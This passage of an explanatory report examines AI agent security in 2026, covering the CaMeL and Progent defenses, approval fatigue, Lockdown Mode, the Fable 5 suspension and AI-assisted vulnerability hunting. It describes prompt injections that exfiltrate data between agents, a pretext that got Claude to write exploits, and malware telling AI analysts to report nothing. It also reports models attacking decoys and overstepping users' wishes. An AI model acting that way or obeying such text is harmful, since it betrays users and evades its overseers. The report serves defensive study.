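1. The privileged model reads only the user's request. It writes a program with three steps: fetch today's messages, have the quarantined model summarize them, and show the user the result.
2. The interpreter fetches the messages and labels them as untrusted.
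3. The quarantined model reads the messages, including the planted request. Even if the request fools it completely, it can only return text.
4. The interpreter stores that text as the summary and moves on to the next step, which is to display it.

The fixed plan stops this attack. The program has no forwarding step, and the privileged model never sees the message that asks for one.

The labels matter when the user's request involves sending something. If the user also wants the contract sent to a colleague whose address is in one of the messages, the plan has to include a send step. The planted text may then get the quarantined model to return the attacker's address. But that address is labeled as coming from an untrusted email, and the rule for sending requires a trusted recipient, so the interpreter blocks the call or asks the user to approve it.

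CaMeL would not stop a false summary. An attacker could use the planted message to make the quarantined model leave out an email about a contract deadline or report that a meeting is off. The program would run exactly as written, but the user would read the wrong summary. The CaMeL paper explicitly excludes attacks whose only harm is in the text. The display step also needs a rule against loading outside images, the route that EchoLeak used.

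### What the protection costs

An agent using CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks while under attack, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent, and no attack within the design's scope succeeded. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports these figures for OpenAI's 2025 model o3. CaMeL also used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens.

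Smaller models lose far more useful work. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking, Slack and travel tasks. They measured how many tasks the models completed without an attack, then let an automated attacker revise its injections based on how often they succeeded.

| Model | Tasks completed, unprotected | Tasks completed, CaMeL | Attack success, unprotected | Attack success, CaMeL |
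|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2% | 52.6% | 8.7% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 89.5% | 38.6% | 16.5% | 0.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2% | 40.4% | 1.8% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2% | 28.1% | 34.7% | 0.3% |

CaMeL is a poor tradeoff for Claude Haiku 4.5 on these tasks. It lowered an attack success rate that was already below 2%, but the agent completed 30 percentage points fewer tasks.

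Much of the difficulty is that the privileged model has to write a program for data it will never see. An ordinary agent can look at a tool's output and work out the format. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) had to describe every tool's output format in advance to get reasonable results from CaMeL. In their tests on AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks for teams of agents, CaMeL reduced the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. For the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the average loss was 13.4 points. The loss may therefore continue to shrink as models improve, though it is still substantial.

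Progent, another research system, preserves more of the agent's ability to complete tasks. A language model writes rules about which tools the agent may use for a task and with what inputs, and ordinary code checks every tool call against those rules. On the four models in the table, Progent lowered task completion by 3.5 to 10.6 percentage points, and adaptive attacks succeeded between 0.5% and 4.6% of the time. On a separate set of more open-ended tasks, however, Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 36.7% without protection and only 1.7% with Progent.

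Open-ended requests are hard for any system that uses the user's request to decide what is allowed. A user might ask an agent to do everything on a to-do list at some web address. The list must determine the agent's actions, so an attacker who can edit it doesn't need to disguise an instruction. Ma and colleagues found that fixed attacks on an unprotected Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in 83.3% of cases where outside text determined the action. The rate was 54.6% when outside text supplied only details, such as the amount of a payment, and 36.2% when the request specified everything. CaMeL can prevent the list from determining actions, but then the agent can't do what its user asked.

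### Old principles and new attacks

In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues compared CaMeL with six similar designs and traced them to computer security ideas from the 1970s. One is least privilege, a principle Saltzer and Schroeder set out in 1975. Another is the reference monitor, a tamper-proof checkpoint that every action must pass and that is small enough for people to verify. Biba's 1977 integrity model bars a program that has read untrusted data from changing trusted data. CaMeL applies a similar rule when it stops an address in an email from determining where a file goes.

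Narisetty and colleagues warn that developers had validated these systems only on fixed sets of attacks. Twelve model-level defenses had also looked strong in such tests until Nasr and colleagues attacked them adaptively. The warning is slightly too broad, because Narisetty and colleagues also acknowledge that Progent's developers had tried some adaptive attacks. But nobody had independently tested the whole group against adaptive attacks.

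Their own test was small and preliminary. They ran Progent with a weak open model from Alibaba and wrote an attack that presented the harmful action as a step the user had already authorized. Progent had reduced the success rate of a standard attack from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the new attack succeeded even less often, at 2.6%. The lower rate may be due more to the attack than to Progent, since the gentler wording probably also made the agent less likely to obey. Progent also reduced the share of tasks completed from 45.2% to 27.1% and needed about 15 times as many model calls. The researchers work for LaunchSafe, which is building its own security tools on this approach, though they present the result cautiously.

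Ma and colleagues provide better evidence. On DeepSeek-v4-Flash, the detector PIGuard stopped every fixed attack but let through 10.5% of adaptive attacks. CaMeL's rates hardly changed between fixed and adaptive attacks on any model, which makes sense because rewording an email does not change its label. Still, the attacker made only six revisions and had no information about which defense was in use. An attacker who knew the defense's rules could look for harmful actions they permit.

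Two studies show how the protection can fail outside the setting it was designed for. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team of three agents, each with its own CaMeL. One agent fetched job applicants' details from a database containing a planted instruction. A coordinating agent included a summary of the results in its message to the third agent, which handled email and Slack. The third agent treated the whole message as a request from its user, wrote a new plan and emailed the applicants' data to the attacker. Every agent followed its own rules, but the untrusted label was lost when one agent wrote to another.

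Such failures were rare in their larger test. Across five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% with a separate CaMeL for each agent. Every remaining success involved text passing from one agent to another in this way. The researchers' fix sends instructions and data between agents separately and keeps the labels attached. No attack succeeded against it.

The other study, *INFUSE* (2026), adapted the main ideas of CaMeL and Progent to agents that work through a command line and found no clear reduction in successful attacks for either. The result applies only to those adaptations, since the researchers did not rebuild the full systems. However, rules about tools plausibly achieve less when a single tool can run almost any command.

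Narisetty and colleagues also point out that every labeling system depends on correct labels at the start. These designs normally trust whatever the user types, so an attacker can bypass the labels by persuading a user to paste in a malicious passage. CaMeL's designers found other leaks. In one, an attacker could cause an error, and the fact that it occurred revealed something about private data.

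### Asking the user

When its rules don't determine whether an action is safe, CaMeL can ask the user, and many simpler agents ask before every important step. This works only if people read and understand the requests. After enough requests, many people approve them by habit, a problem known as approval fatigue.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so this figure alone does not show carelessness. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one prompt in each session with an obviously dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

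The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer with files to lose. Anthropic also published the study to justify replacing most prompts with an automatic check. But problems with user review appear in reports of real damage too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that such problems contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31, the prompt gave too little information, such as a script's name but not what the script would do.

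People do better with fewer and clearer approval requests. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) had 113 people who did not work in software supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. No attacker was involved. Participants who reviewed a plain-language description of every action blocked about 60% of the seven.

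Another group of participants first wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, and blocked only about 40% of unwanted actions. Most of their rules required the agent to ask each time, and participants then approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions they were asked about. Writing rules may have made them trust the remaining requests more, but the study could not isolate the cause.

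Better approval prompts can help with attacks that no single step reveals. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who wants an auditor to receive only summary totals. A planted note gets the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a report. The agent then asks to send the report to the auditor, and both the recipient and the file name look right.

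In a test of four kinds of approval prompt, 80 volunteers each made 12 decisions. When the prompt gave only a short description of the next step, they approved 55.0% of unsafe requests. Adding the exact details of the action lowered this to 43.3%, and adding the user's original instructions and a full history lowered it to 32.5%. Also stating the combined consequence, in this case that the file contained raw rows, lowered it to 24.2%, although chance could explain that last improvement.

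The better prompt took longer to read, raising the median time per decision from 16 seconds to 33. At that pace, 100 prompts would take 55 minutes, and people might start clicking through them again. The study's sessions were too short to show whether the benefit lasts.

Anthropic's alternative is to let auto mode's classifier decide on most actions. In the experiment with planted commands, it blocked 89%. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the web pages or files the agent has read, so a planted instruction cannot reach it directly. It also does not receive the agent's explanations, which might lead it to allow something harmful. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

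Unlike CaMeL's rules, this check relies on a model's judgment. In an earlier test on 52 real cases where Claude had overstepped its user's wishes, the classifier missed 17%, often because it treated a vague request as permission for a drastic action. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode

Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT's optional setting against data theft, uses fixed rules, so no person or model has to judge each action. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* gives the details:

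| Feature | What changes in Lockdown Mode |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | Uses only stored copies of pages |
| Images | ChatGPT may not show them in ordinary replies or fetch them from the web; uploads and image generation still work |
| Deep Research and agent mode | Off |
| Code in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing workspace | Users cannot give it network access |
| File downloads | ChatGPT cannot fetch files for analysis; users can still upload them |
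| Connected apps, personal accounts | Live access and changes blocked where they conflict with the protection |
| Connected apps, managed workspaces | Administrators choose which to allow |

Having ChatGPT read copies of pages that OpenAI already holds blocks thefts like ShadowLeak, because the attacker's server receives no request. But the results may be old or missing.

OpenAI introduced the setting for organizations in February 2026 and extended it to personal accounts in June. Its intended users include executives and security teams at prominent organizations, and OpenAI says most people don't need it. But Willison concludes that ChatGPT's default settings do not reliably protect against a determined attempt to steal data.

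OpenAI does not promise that Lockdown Mode will stop every data theft, and Check Point's pop-up bypass, since fixed, was one way around it. The setting also does not keep injections out of the model's context window, so an instruction in a stored page or an uploaded file can still make an answer wrong. Memory stays on, and Codex keeps whatever network access it had. Users can also turn the protection off for a single chat.

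In managed workspaces, the damage a hijacked chatbot can do depends largely on which apps administrators leave on. Even a trusted app can leak data if the agent can use it to write somewhere an attacker can read, such as a comment on a shared document. OpenAI advises administrators not to enable such actions unless they are sure that only trusted people will see the result.

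## The June 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, the U.S. government barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 after Amazon researchers found a way around the model's cyber safeguards. Anthropic shut the model off for everyone until July 1. The company that runs a chatbot normally decides how to respond when someone gets past its safeguards. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, reports that the government had never before used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use. The government and Anthropic disagreed mainly about how dangerous the bypass was, and the industry had no agreed way to measure that.

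### Two products on one model

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. They are the same underlying model, and *Claude Fable 5*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, lists the same specifications and price for both. Fable was for the general public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of security defenders and infrastructure providers.

Only Fable's safeguards, therefore, kept the public from using Mythos's hacking abilities. The most important were classifiers that screened each exchange. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable passed certain requests to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, instead of answering them. These included some about hacking, biology and chemistry, and some from people trying to copy Fable's abilities by training another model on its answers.

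This arrangement let Anthropic sell a model whose full abilities it considered too dangerous for general release. But a user who gets past the classifiers reaches the same model that Anthropic otherwise reserves for vetted defenders. How much that user gains depends on whether the jailbreak is narrow or universal.

Anthropic expected some jailbreaks and tried to limit what they could unlock. It set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a minor bypass would let only those through. In the month before launch, it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on cyber safeguards. It also began keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days so it could investigate attacks, a change it said hurt it with customers.

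### A hacker's claim

The first public claim of a jailbreak came shortly after the release and was separate from Amazon's finding. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator said that prompts involving several AI agents had gotten Fable to give useful information on hacking, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. Pliny posted screenshots and, supposedly, the model's system prompt.

Anthropic told SecurityWeek that Fable had not produced some of the outputs and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information. It said Pliny had coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, which is possible with nearly all language models, but had not bypassed the separate classifiers that guard against the worst uses. A wider review of recent use found no case in which anyone had bypassed them.

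This disagreement is partly about what "jailbreak" means. Getting a model to answer something its developer trained it to refuse is a jailbreak in the ordinary sense, even if the answer doesn't help an attacker. Anthropic used the term only for attacks that defeat its main safeguards and give real help with something dangerous. The leaked system prompt matters less, since Anthropic publishes its system prompts.

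### Amazon's finding and the shutdown

The Amazon researchers got Fable to identify several software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the method as essentially asking the model to read a specific codebase and fix any flaws in it.

Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, yet it took the report to the government first, according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic launches new safety classifier to block jailbreak technique Amazon flagged* (2026). It is unclear whether Amazon ran the tests on its own initiative. Nolan cites a Politico source who said the government had asked for Amazon's opinion of the model. The company would say only that governments often seek its advice on security risks.

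Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reconstructs the next 24 hours from unnamed sources on both sides. Amazon called administration officials on the evening of Thursday, June 11, and at least five other companies called that night or the next morning. On Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern and gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable and Mythos.

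Anthropic did not do so, and it received a written order at 5:21 p.m. The order used the Commerce Department's export controls to bar access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. It did not bar American users, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone and left its older models running. Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, recorded the shutdown with a script that sent Fable a greeting about once a minute. The model stopped answering at 9:59 p.m.

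Without notice, companies in finance, health care and critical infrastructure lost a model they had built into their daily operations. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need their own controls to establish users' nationality. A developer with such controls could have obeyed the same order without cutting off Americans.

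### Whether the bypass justified the order

White House adviser David Sacks said over the following weekend that a partner trusted by both the government and Anthropic had found a jailbreak, and that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks said Amodei refused and the administration reluctantly imposed the controls. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident, and that the government would not have issued the order if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

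Anthropic complained that the order gave no details of the security concern and that officials had given the company only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. It believed the matter was a misunderstanding. The two accounts differ on how much the government explained, but they agree that officials wanted the model withdrawn and that Anthropic argued instead. Anthropic probably could not have produced a proper fix in 90 minutes, since it developed its eventual fix during more than two weeks of talks. Pausing access was more feasible, but Fable stayed online for more than four and a half hours after the written order arrived.

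Anthropic argued mainly that the bypass gave an attacker almost nothing new. To check this, it gave the same work to other models, and several found the same flaws, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of an exploit.

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, reached a similar view after seeing Amazon's report. Anthropic had shared it with her, but she was an outsider, and few others in the dispute had publicly judged Amazon's evidence directly. She told Axios that the researchers had found flaws by asking what any defender would ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report.

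These comparisons are good evidence that the answers Amazon obtained were harmless enough, but weaker evidence that the method was harmless. An administration official told Axios that the government did not see other models as national security threats because none exceeded the level Mythos had set. On that view, officials had reason to worry about what the same bypass might get from Fable on a harder problem that Haiku could not solve. Anthropic writes that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but its account includes no results from harder targets.

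Anthropic's description of the finding also changed. On June 12 it described a small number of minor, already known flaws and did not mention exploit code. On June 30 it mentioned the code but still called the whole finding routine defensive work. Defenders do write such code to prove that a flaw is real, but Anthropic lists exploit development among the high-risk activities that Fable should block, and says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. At least the exploit code, then, seems to have gone beyond the harmless requests that Anthropic blocks only as a precaution.

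Nolan cites a Semafor report that gives another reason for urgency: the government suspected that a group linked to China was already using the jailbreak. Semafor could not establish what evidence the government had, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised the subject with the company. Some observers instead suspected a political motive, because Anthropic was already fighting a Pentagon decision to label it a supply chain risk, but Sacks denied any connection.

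Anthropic also objected to the precedent, writing that applying the same standard to everyone, with models recalled over one narrow jailbreak, would essentially halt new releases across the industry. Testers have found jailbreaks in every leading model they have studied closely, which supports this claim. The UK's AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a much broader failure than the one Amazon reported, and GPT-5.5 stayed on the market. The government distinguished the two cases by the models' capabilities, with little regard to how badly their safeguards had failed.

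### What Anthropic changed

On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of U.S. organizations. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable began returning to users worldwide the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model.

The main technical change was a new classifier trained on the behavior in Amazon's report. Anthropic reports that it blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, and that the remaining cases may yield information too vague to help an attacker. Because this result is for a known attack, it is weak evidence of how the classifier would perform against someone who revised the technique to evade it.

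A blocked request still goes to Opus 4.8, and the user receives a notice. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8 could also find the reported flaws and write the exploit demonstration, so the new classifier may not stop users from getting the answers that led to the shutdown. It does make it harder to reach the stronger model by this route, which was the government's concern.

CAISI, the Commerce Department center that tests AI models, examined both the original and the changed safeguards. Anthropic writes that the center's researchers agreed both versions were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the government's own testers did not think the original safeguards were generally weak, which makes the shutdown harder to justify on technical grounds alone.

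The change caused more false alarms in routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic gives no figure for the increase. Anthropic seems to have eased the problem in a later model, since *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Claude Opus 5 hands requests to Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity reasons less often than Fable 5 did.

In July, the research organization FAR.AI tested Fable 5 with its revised safeguards, along with three other leading models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak each model reliably enough to get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Elon Musk's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted the attacks. The test did not include Fable 5 with its pre-shutdown safeguards, so it cannot show how much the new classifier contributed.

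Anthropic also made several commitments to the government, some of which continued earlier cooperation. It will give officials earlier access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, along with the models' safeguards, and provide staff to help test them. It will notify officials of significant jailbreaks and share its threat reports with them before publication. It also promised dedicated teams and computing power for joint research, and said it would work toward a voluntary industry-wide security standard.

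Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, reports that in August the White House completed a framework for voluntary testing.

Anthropic opened a program for outside researchers to report cyber jailbreaks in Fable. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* praises the program's openness. Anyone can submit a finding without signing a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic. But the program pays nothing and does not cover jailbreaks in other areas, such as biological weapons.

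### A scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic blamed some of the confusion in June on the lack of a common standard for deciding which jailbreaks are urgent. It began drafting one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) notes that the scale is modeled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate ordinary software flaws.

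The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A reviewer scores a jailbreak on four criteria and adds the scores to get a level. The table applies the criteria to public descriptions of the Amazon finding.

| Criterion | What scores high | What scores low | The Amazon finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Expert-level help that existing tools cannot give | Results that other tools or models can match | Zero, if Anthropic's comparisons are right |
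| Breadth | One technique works on many targets and kinds of attack | It works on a single flaw | Above zero, since it found several flaws |
| Ease of weaponization | Works within a try or two, with little skill | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Probably high, as the request was simple |
| Discoverability | Already public or very easy to find | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Unclear: Amazon reported it privately, but others might think of it |

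If the capability gain in the first row is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak rates CJS-0, the bottom of the scale. On Anthropic's evidence, the finding that led to two models being taken offline worldwide belongs at that level.

That result deserves some caution because Anthropic ran the comparisons and led the drafting of the scale after the dispute began. The choice of baseline largely decides the result in Anthropic's favor. The scale compares a jailbreak's results with what attackers can already get elsewhere, whereas the officials were comparing Fable with every less capable model. If someone showed that Amazon's method also uncovered flaws no other model could find, the capability gain would no longer be zero and the other criteria would count.

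The draft lets a reviewer raise the calculated level but never lower it. A reviewer might raise it when a jailbreak exposes a serious new flaw in widely used software, has no quick remedy, or becomes more dangerous when combined with other known weaknesses. None of these clearly applies to the Amazon finding. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives Anthropic's examples of the extremes. A publicly shared prompt that switches off safety behavior across many kinds of attack rates CJS-4, and a database injection example like those in common tutorials rates CJS-0.

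If a rival releases an equally capable model with weak safeguards, a jailbreak of Fable gives attackers less that they could not get elsewhere. Because the baseline moves, the jailbreak's rating then falls even though Fable is no safer. Such a rating is sensible for deciding which report to handle first, but it would be a poor way to judge how well a company protects its own model.

Reviewers may also disagree, as they do with CVSS. Microsoft and the U.S. National Vulnerability Database gave the EchoLeak flaw in Copilot quite different scores, even though both could examine a specific piece of software. Someone rating a jailbreak has to estimate what a model might do with prompts nobody has tried.

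The industry has not yet settled on a standard. In November the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, proposed its own rating system, according to Ferreira's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (2026). Like Anthropic's draft, it is modeled on CVSS, and it grades jailbreaks by similar criteria: the abilities they add, their scope and how easily attackers can deploy them.

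## Chatbots as defensive tools

Fable 5 was suspended over a request to read some code and fix its flaws, which is ordinary work for defenders. Models now find flaws faster than people can fix them. Defenders also use chatbots to examine alerts, malicious programs and fraud, though there is less evidence for those uses.

### Finding and fixing software flaws

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a two-year contest called the AI Cyber Challenge for systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. In the final, in August 2025, the systems together found 54 of the flaws that the organizers had planted in open-source software, and repaired 43 of them. They missed roughly a quarter of the planted flaws, a share DARPA could calculate because it knew the total, which nobody knows for real software.

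Anthropic began a much larger effort on real software, Project Glasswing, on April 7, 2026. It gave about 50 organizations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public. The organizations included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan (Quartz, 2026). Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that these partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in the first month. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and considered the model's false alarm rate better than that of human testers. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla's figure is the most useful of these because it covers flaws that were fixed.

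By July the partners' total had reached at least 129,000 verified flaws. Todd notes in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that this number comes from a survey that only some partners answered, and that fewer than half of the respondents disclosed how many flaws they had patched.

*Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that tests of Mythos also found vulnerabilities in government systems.

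Outsiders can check more of Anthropic's own scan of open-source projects. By late May, reviewers, most of them from six independent security firms, had examined 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical. Of these, 90.6% were real flaws, but only 62.4% were high or critical. More than a quarter were therefore real but less severe than the model had rated them.

Repairs have lagged far behind. By then, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 high or critical flaws Anthropic had reported to them, and some had asked the company to slow down. By November 2, the scan had produced 37,966 possible flaws of all severities. Anthropic had reported 5,087 of them to 680 projects, and 629 had patches.

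*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), from VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, gives a lower figure of 217 fixes and calls the result a staggering failure. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, traced the difference to how fixes were counted. The 217 are entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while the 629 also include patches from maintainers who never answered the report. The higher figure is fairer, but even by that count only about 12% of reported flaws had a patch.

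VulnCheck also doubts Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of findings are real. Anthropic (2026) applies that rate only to the findings that outside firms have reviewed, about 17% of the total. The 94.2% also includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers have decided not to fix. A duplicate is a real flaw, but reporting it again may only take up the maintainer's time.

The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, have gained little from that time. Cornelißen reports that in May their lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, spent hours checking five supposedly confirmed Mythos findings, and only one held up, as a low-severity flaw. VulnCheck found that, of 34 later reports that curl published, the project had rejected 19 because they didn't describe vulnerabilities, accepted six as low severity and not yet assessed nine. Anthropic sent many of its later reports, nearly 5,000 by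 October, without human review because the projects had asked for them that way.

Checking findings before reporting them seems to help get flaws fixed. Cornelißen's small service checks every finding and supplies evidence that a maintainer can reproduce. It reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and 80% now have fixes. Cornelißen has a stake in that comparison, and a small service can choose projects whose maintainers respond. Companies that scan their own code also do better than volunteers at fixing flaws. In three weeks, customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning product, used Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws.

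The security writer Bruce Schneier objected to how much of this rests on Anthropic's word. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he found something "fishy" in how few flaws had patches, and rejected the common belief that Mythos finds flaws better than other models. Anthropic partly addresses the complaint about secrecy with a ledger, where it publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding before the details. Anyone can later use the fingerprint to confirm that Anthropic has not rewritten the record, but not to confirm that the flaw is real or serious.

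### Alerts, malware and fraud

Security teams also use models to sort alerts, analyze malicious programs and recognize deceptive messages. In one case Anthropic describes, Mythos Preview helped a bank detect and stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal took over a customer's email account and made calls posing as the customer. Without a count of the legitimate transfers the model flagged or the frauds it missed, other banks can't predict from this case how well the model would work for them.

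An AI tool that does any of these jobs has to read text that attackers wrote, so it is exposed to prompt injection. In June 2025 Check Point described a malicious program that contained a message instructing AI analysts to report that they had found nothing harmful. The message did not work on the models Check Point tried. The attack on Cline had worse consequences because the Claude model that sorted Cline's bug reports could run commands.

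Attackers can also plant instructions for a chatbot in logs and source code. Anyone who visits a website can choose some of the text that the server records, and anyone who proposes a change to a program can write comments in it. If the defender uses a public model, the attacker can privately test different wordings on it until one works, and only then release the malicious program.

Least privilege would have limited the damage at Cline, since sorting bug reports does not require running commands. It helps much less when the attacker only wants a wrong verdict, because a model that only labels files safe or dangerous can still produce the wrong label, much as CaMeL's quarantined model can still produce a false summary. Defenders are therefore safer if they treat the model's verdict as one piece of evidence and keep checks that do not depend on it, such as running the file on an isolated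 machine and recording what it does.

### Decoys for AI attackers

Defenders can also use prompt injection. In 2024, researchers at George Mason University built Mantis, a system that plants instructions in its responses to an automated intruder. These instructions either trap the intruder's model in pointless exploration or turn it against the attacker's own machine. The researchers reported success against more than 95% of the automated attacks they tested.

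The models in that test are now old, and developers have since trained newer ones to ignore planted instructions. The successful injections from the Gray Swan competition rarely worked on the most robust model, so planted instructions should work best against criminals who use weaker models. The instructions may also mislead a company's own agents if those agents read the same files.

A decoy that contains no instructions, such as a false password or an imitation server, avoids some of these problems. Employees have no reason to touch it, so any attempt to use it is a warning. After its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and placed decoys in the surrounding security systems to test whether a model would attack the decoys instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attacked the decoys in 56% of tests, while GPT-6 Astra never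 did.

OpenAI designed that experiment to detect unauthorized behavior, so Astra's result does not mean it would avoid a decoy if a criminal told it to search a network for passwords. But Sol's result shows that decoys can attract an AI agent even when nobody directs it toward them.

### How three researchers used Claude to enter OpenAI

In July 2026, three researchers at Hacktron, a small security firm, used Claude to break into OpenAI, and in September they published an account of how they had done it. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic's Claude helped cybersecurity researchers breach OpenAI* (2026) describes a chain of two flaws, one in the software of OpenAI's community forum and one in its sign-on system.

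The forum passed certain uploaded images to a code library with a flaw that let a crafted image run commands on the server. *Researchers used Claude to hack OpenAI* (Bradbury, 2026) reports that the researchers used Claude Opus 4.8 to find this problem but could not get the model to build an exploit that worked reliably on the forum's normal setup. Anthropic released Opus 5 on the evening of July 24. *Claude Didn't Hack OpenAI. OpenAI's OpSec Did* (Trent, 2026) reports that the new model produced a working exploit in about three hours and that the researchers then adapted it to the forum's server.

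The sign-on flaw let the researchers go from breaking into a help forum to taking over the ChatGPT and Codex accounts of people who had logged in to it, including OpenAI employees. One employee's Codex account was connected to OpenAI's private code. To prove they had access, the researchers had Codex propose a harmless change to that code. They say they stopped there and read none of the source code. The operation took less than 72 hours.

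OpenAI repaired the sign-on flaw about 14 hours after the first report and paid $6,500. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *Indian Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude To Breach OpenAI Systems* that the model's work cost under $3,000. Trent says this sum covered a wider campaign against many companies whose software handled images in the same way.

Headlines that credited Claude with the hack left out much of the human work. The researchers chose the target, built the test setup and found the sign-on flaw. A fix for the forum's vulnerable library already existed, but the library's developers had not labeled it a security fix, and the version on the server did not include it.

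The case also complicates the idea that authorization separates defense from attack. OpenAI's bug bounty covered the sign-on flaw but not tests of the forum software, so the researchers had permission for only part of what they did. Trent adds that Claude refused to write exploits against live remote systems until the researchers made the target look like a hacking competition. Criminals use the same kind of false pretext, and the researchers differed from them in what they did after gaining access.

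OpenAI has since begun working formally with Hacktron to find vulnerabilities in its own systems, according to a notice at the top of *How an OpenAI Model Hacked Hugging Face* (Pedhapati).

### Who gets the less restricted models

Trusted access programs try to establish whether a user is authorized before the conversation starts. The AI company vets applicants and gives approved accounts a model that refuses less. OpenAI started its program, Trusted Access for Cyber, with the model GPT-5.3-Codex. According to daily.dev's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, individuals verify their identity, companies can request access for whole teams, and the most permissive tier is by invitation.

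On October 6, 2026, Anthropic merged Glasswing and an older verification program into three tiers. Todd reports who can apply for each tier and how often Anthropic's safeguards intervened in 50 trials of a test that simulates multistage attacks.

| Access | Who can apply | What it unlocks | Trials blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| General release | Anyone | No extra cyber work | All, at the first prompt |
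| Defense | Infrastructure operators of any size, smaller security firms, open-source maintainers, researchers who have reported flaws before | Incident response, malware analysis, checking of flaws | 46 of 50 |
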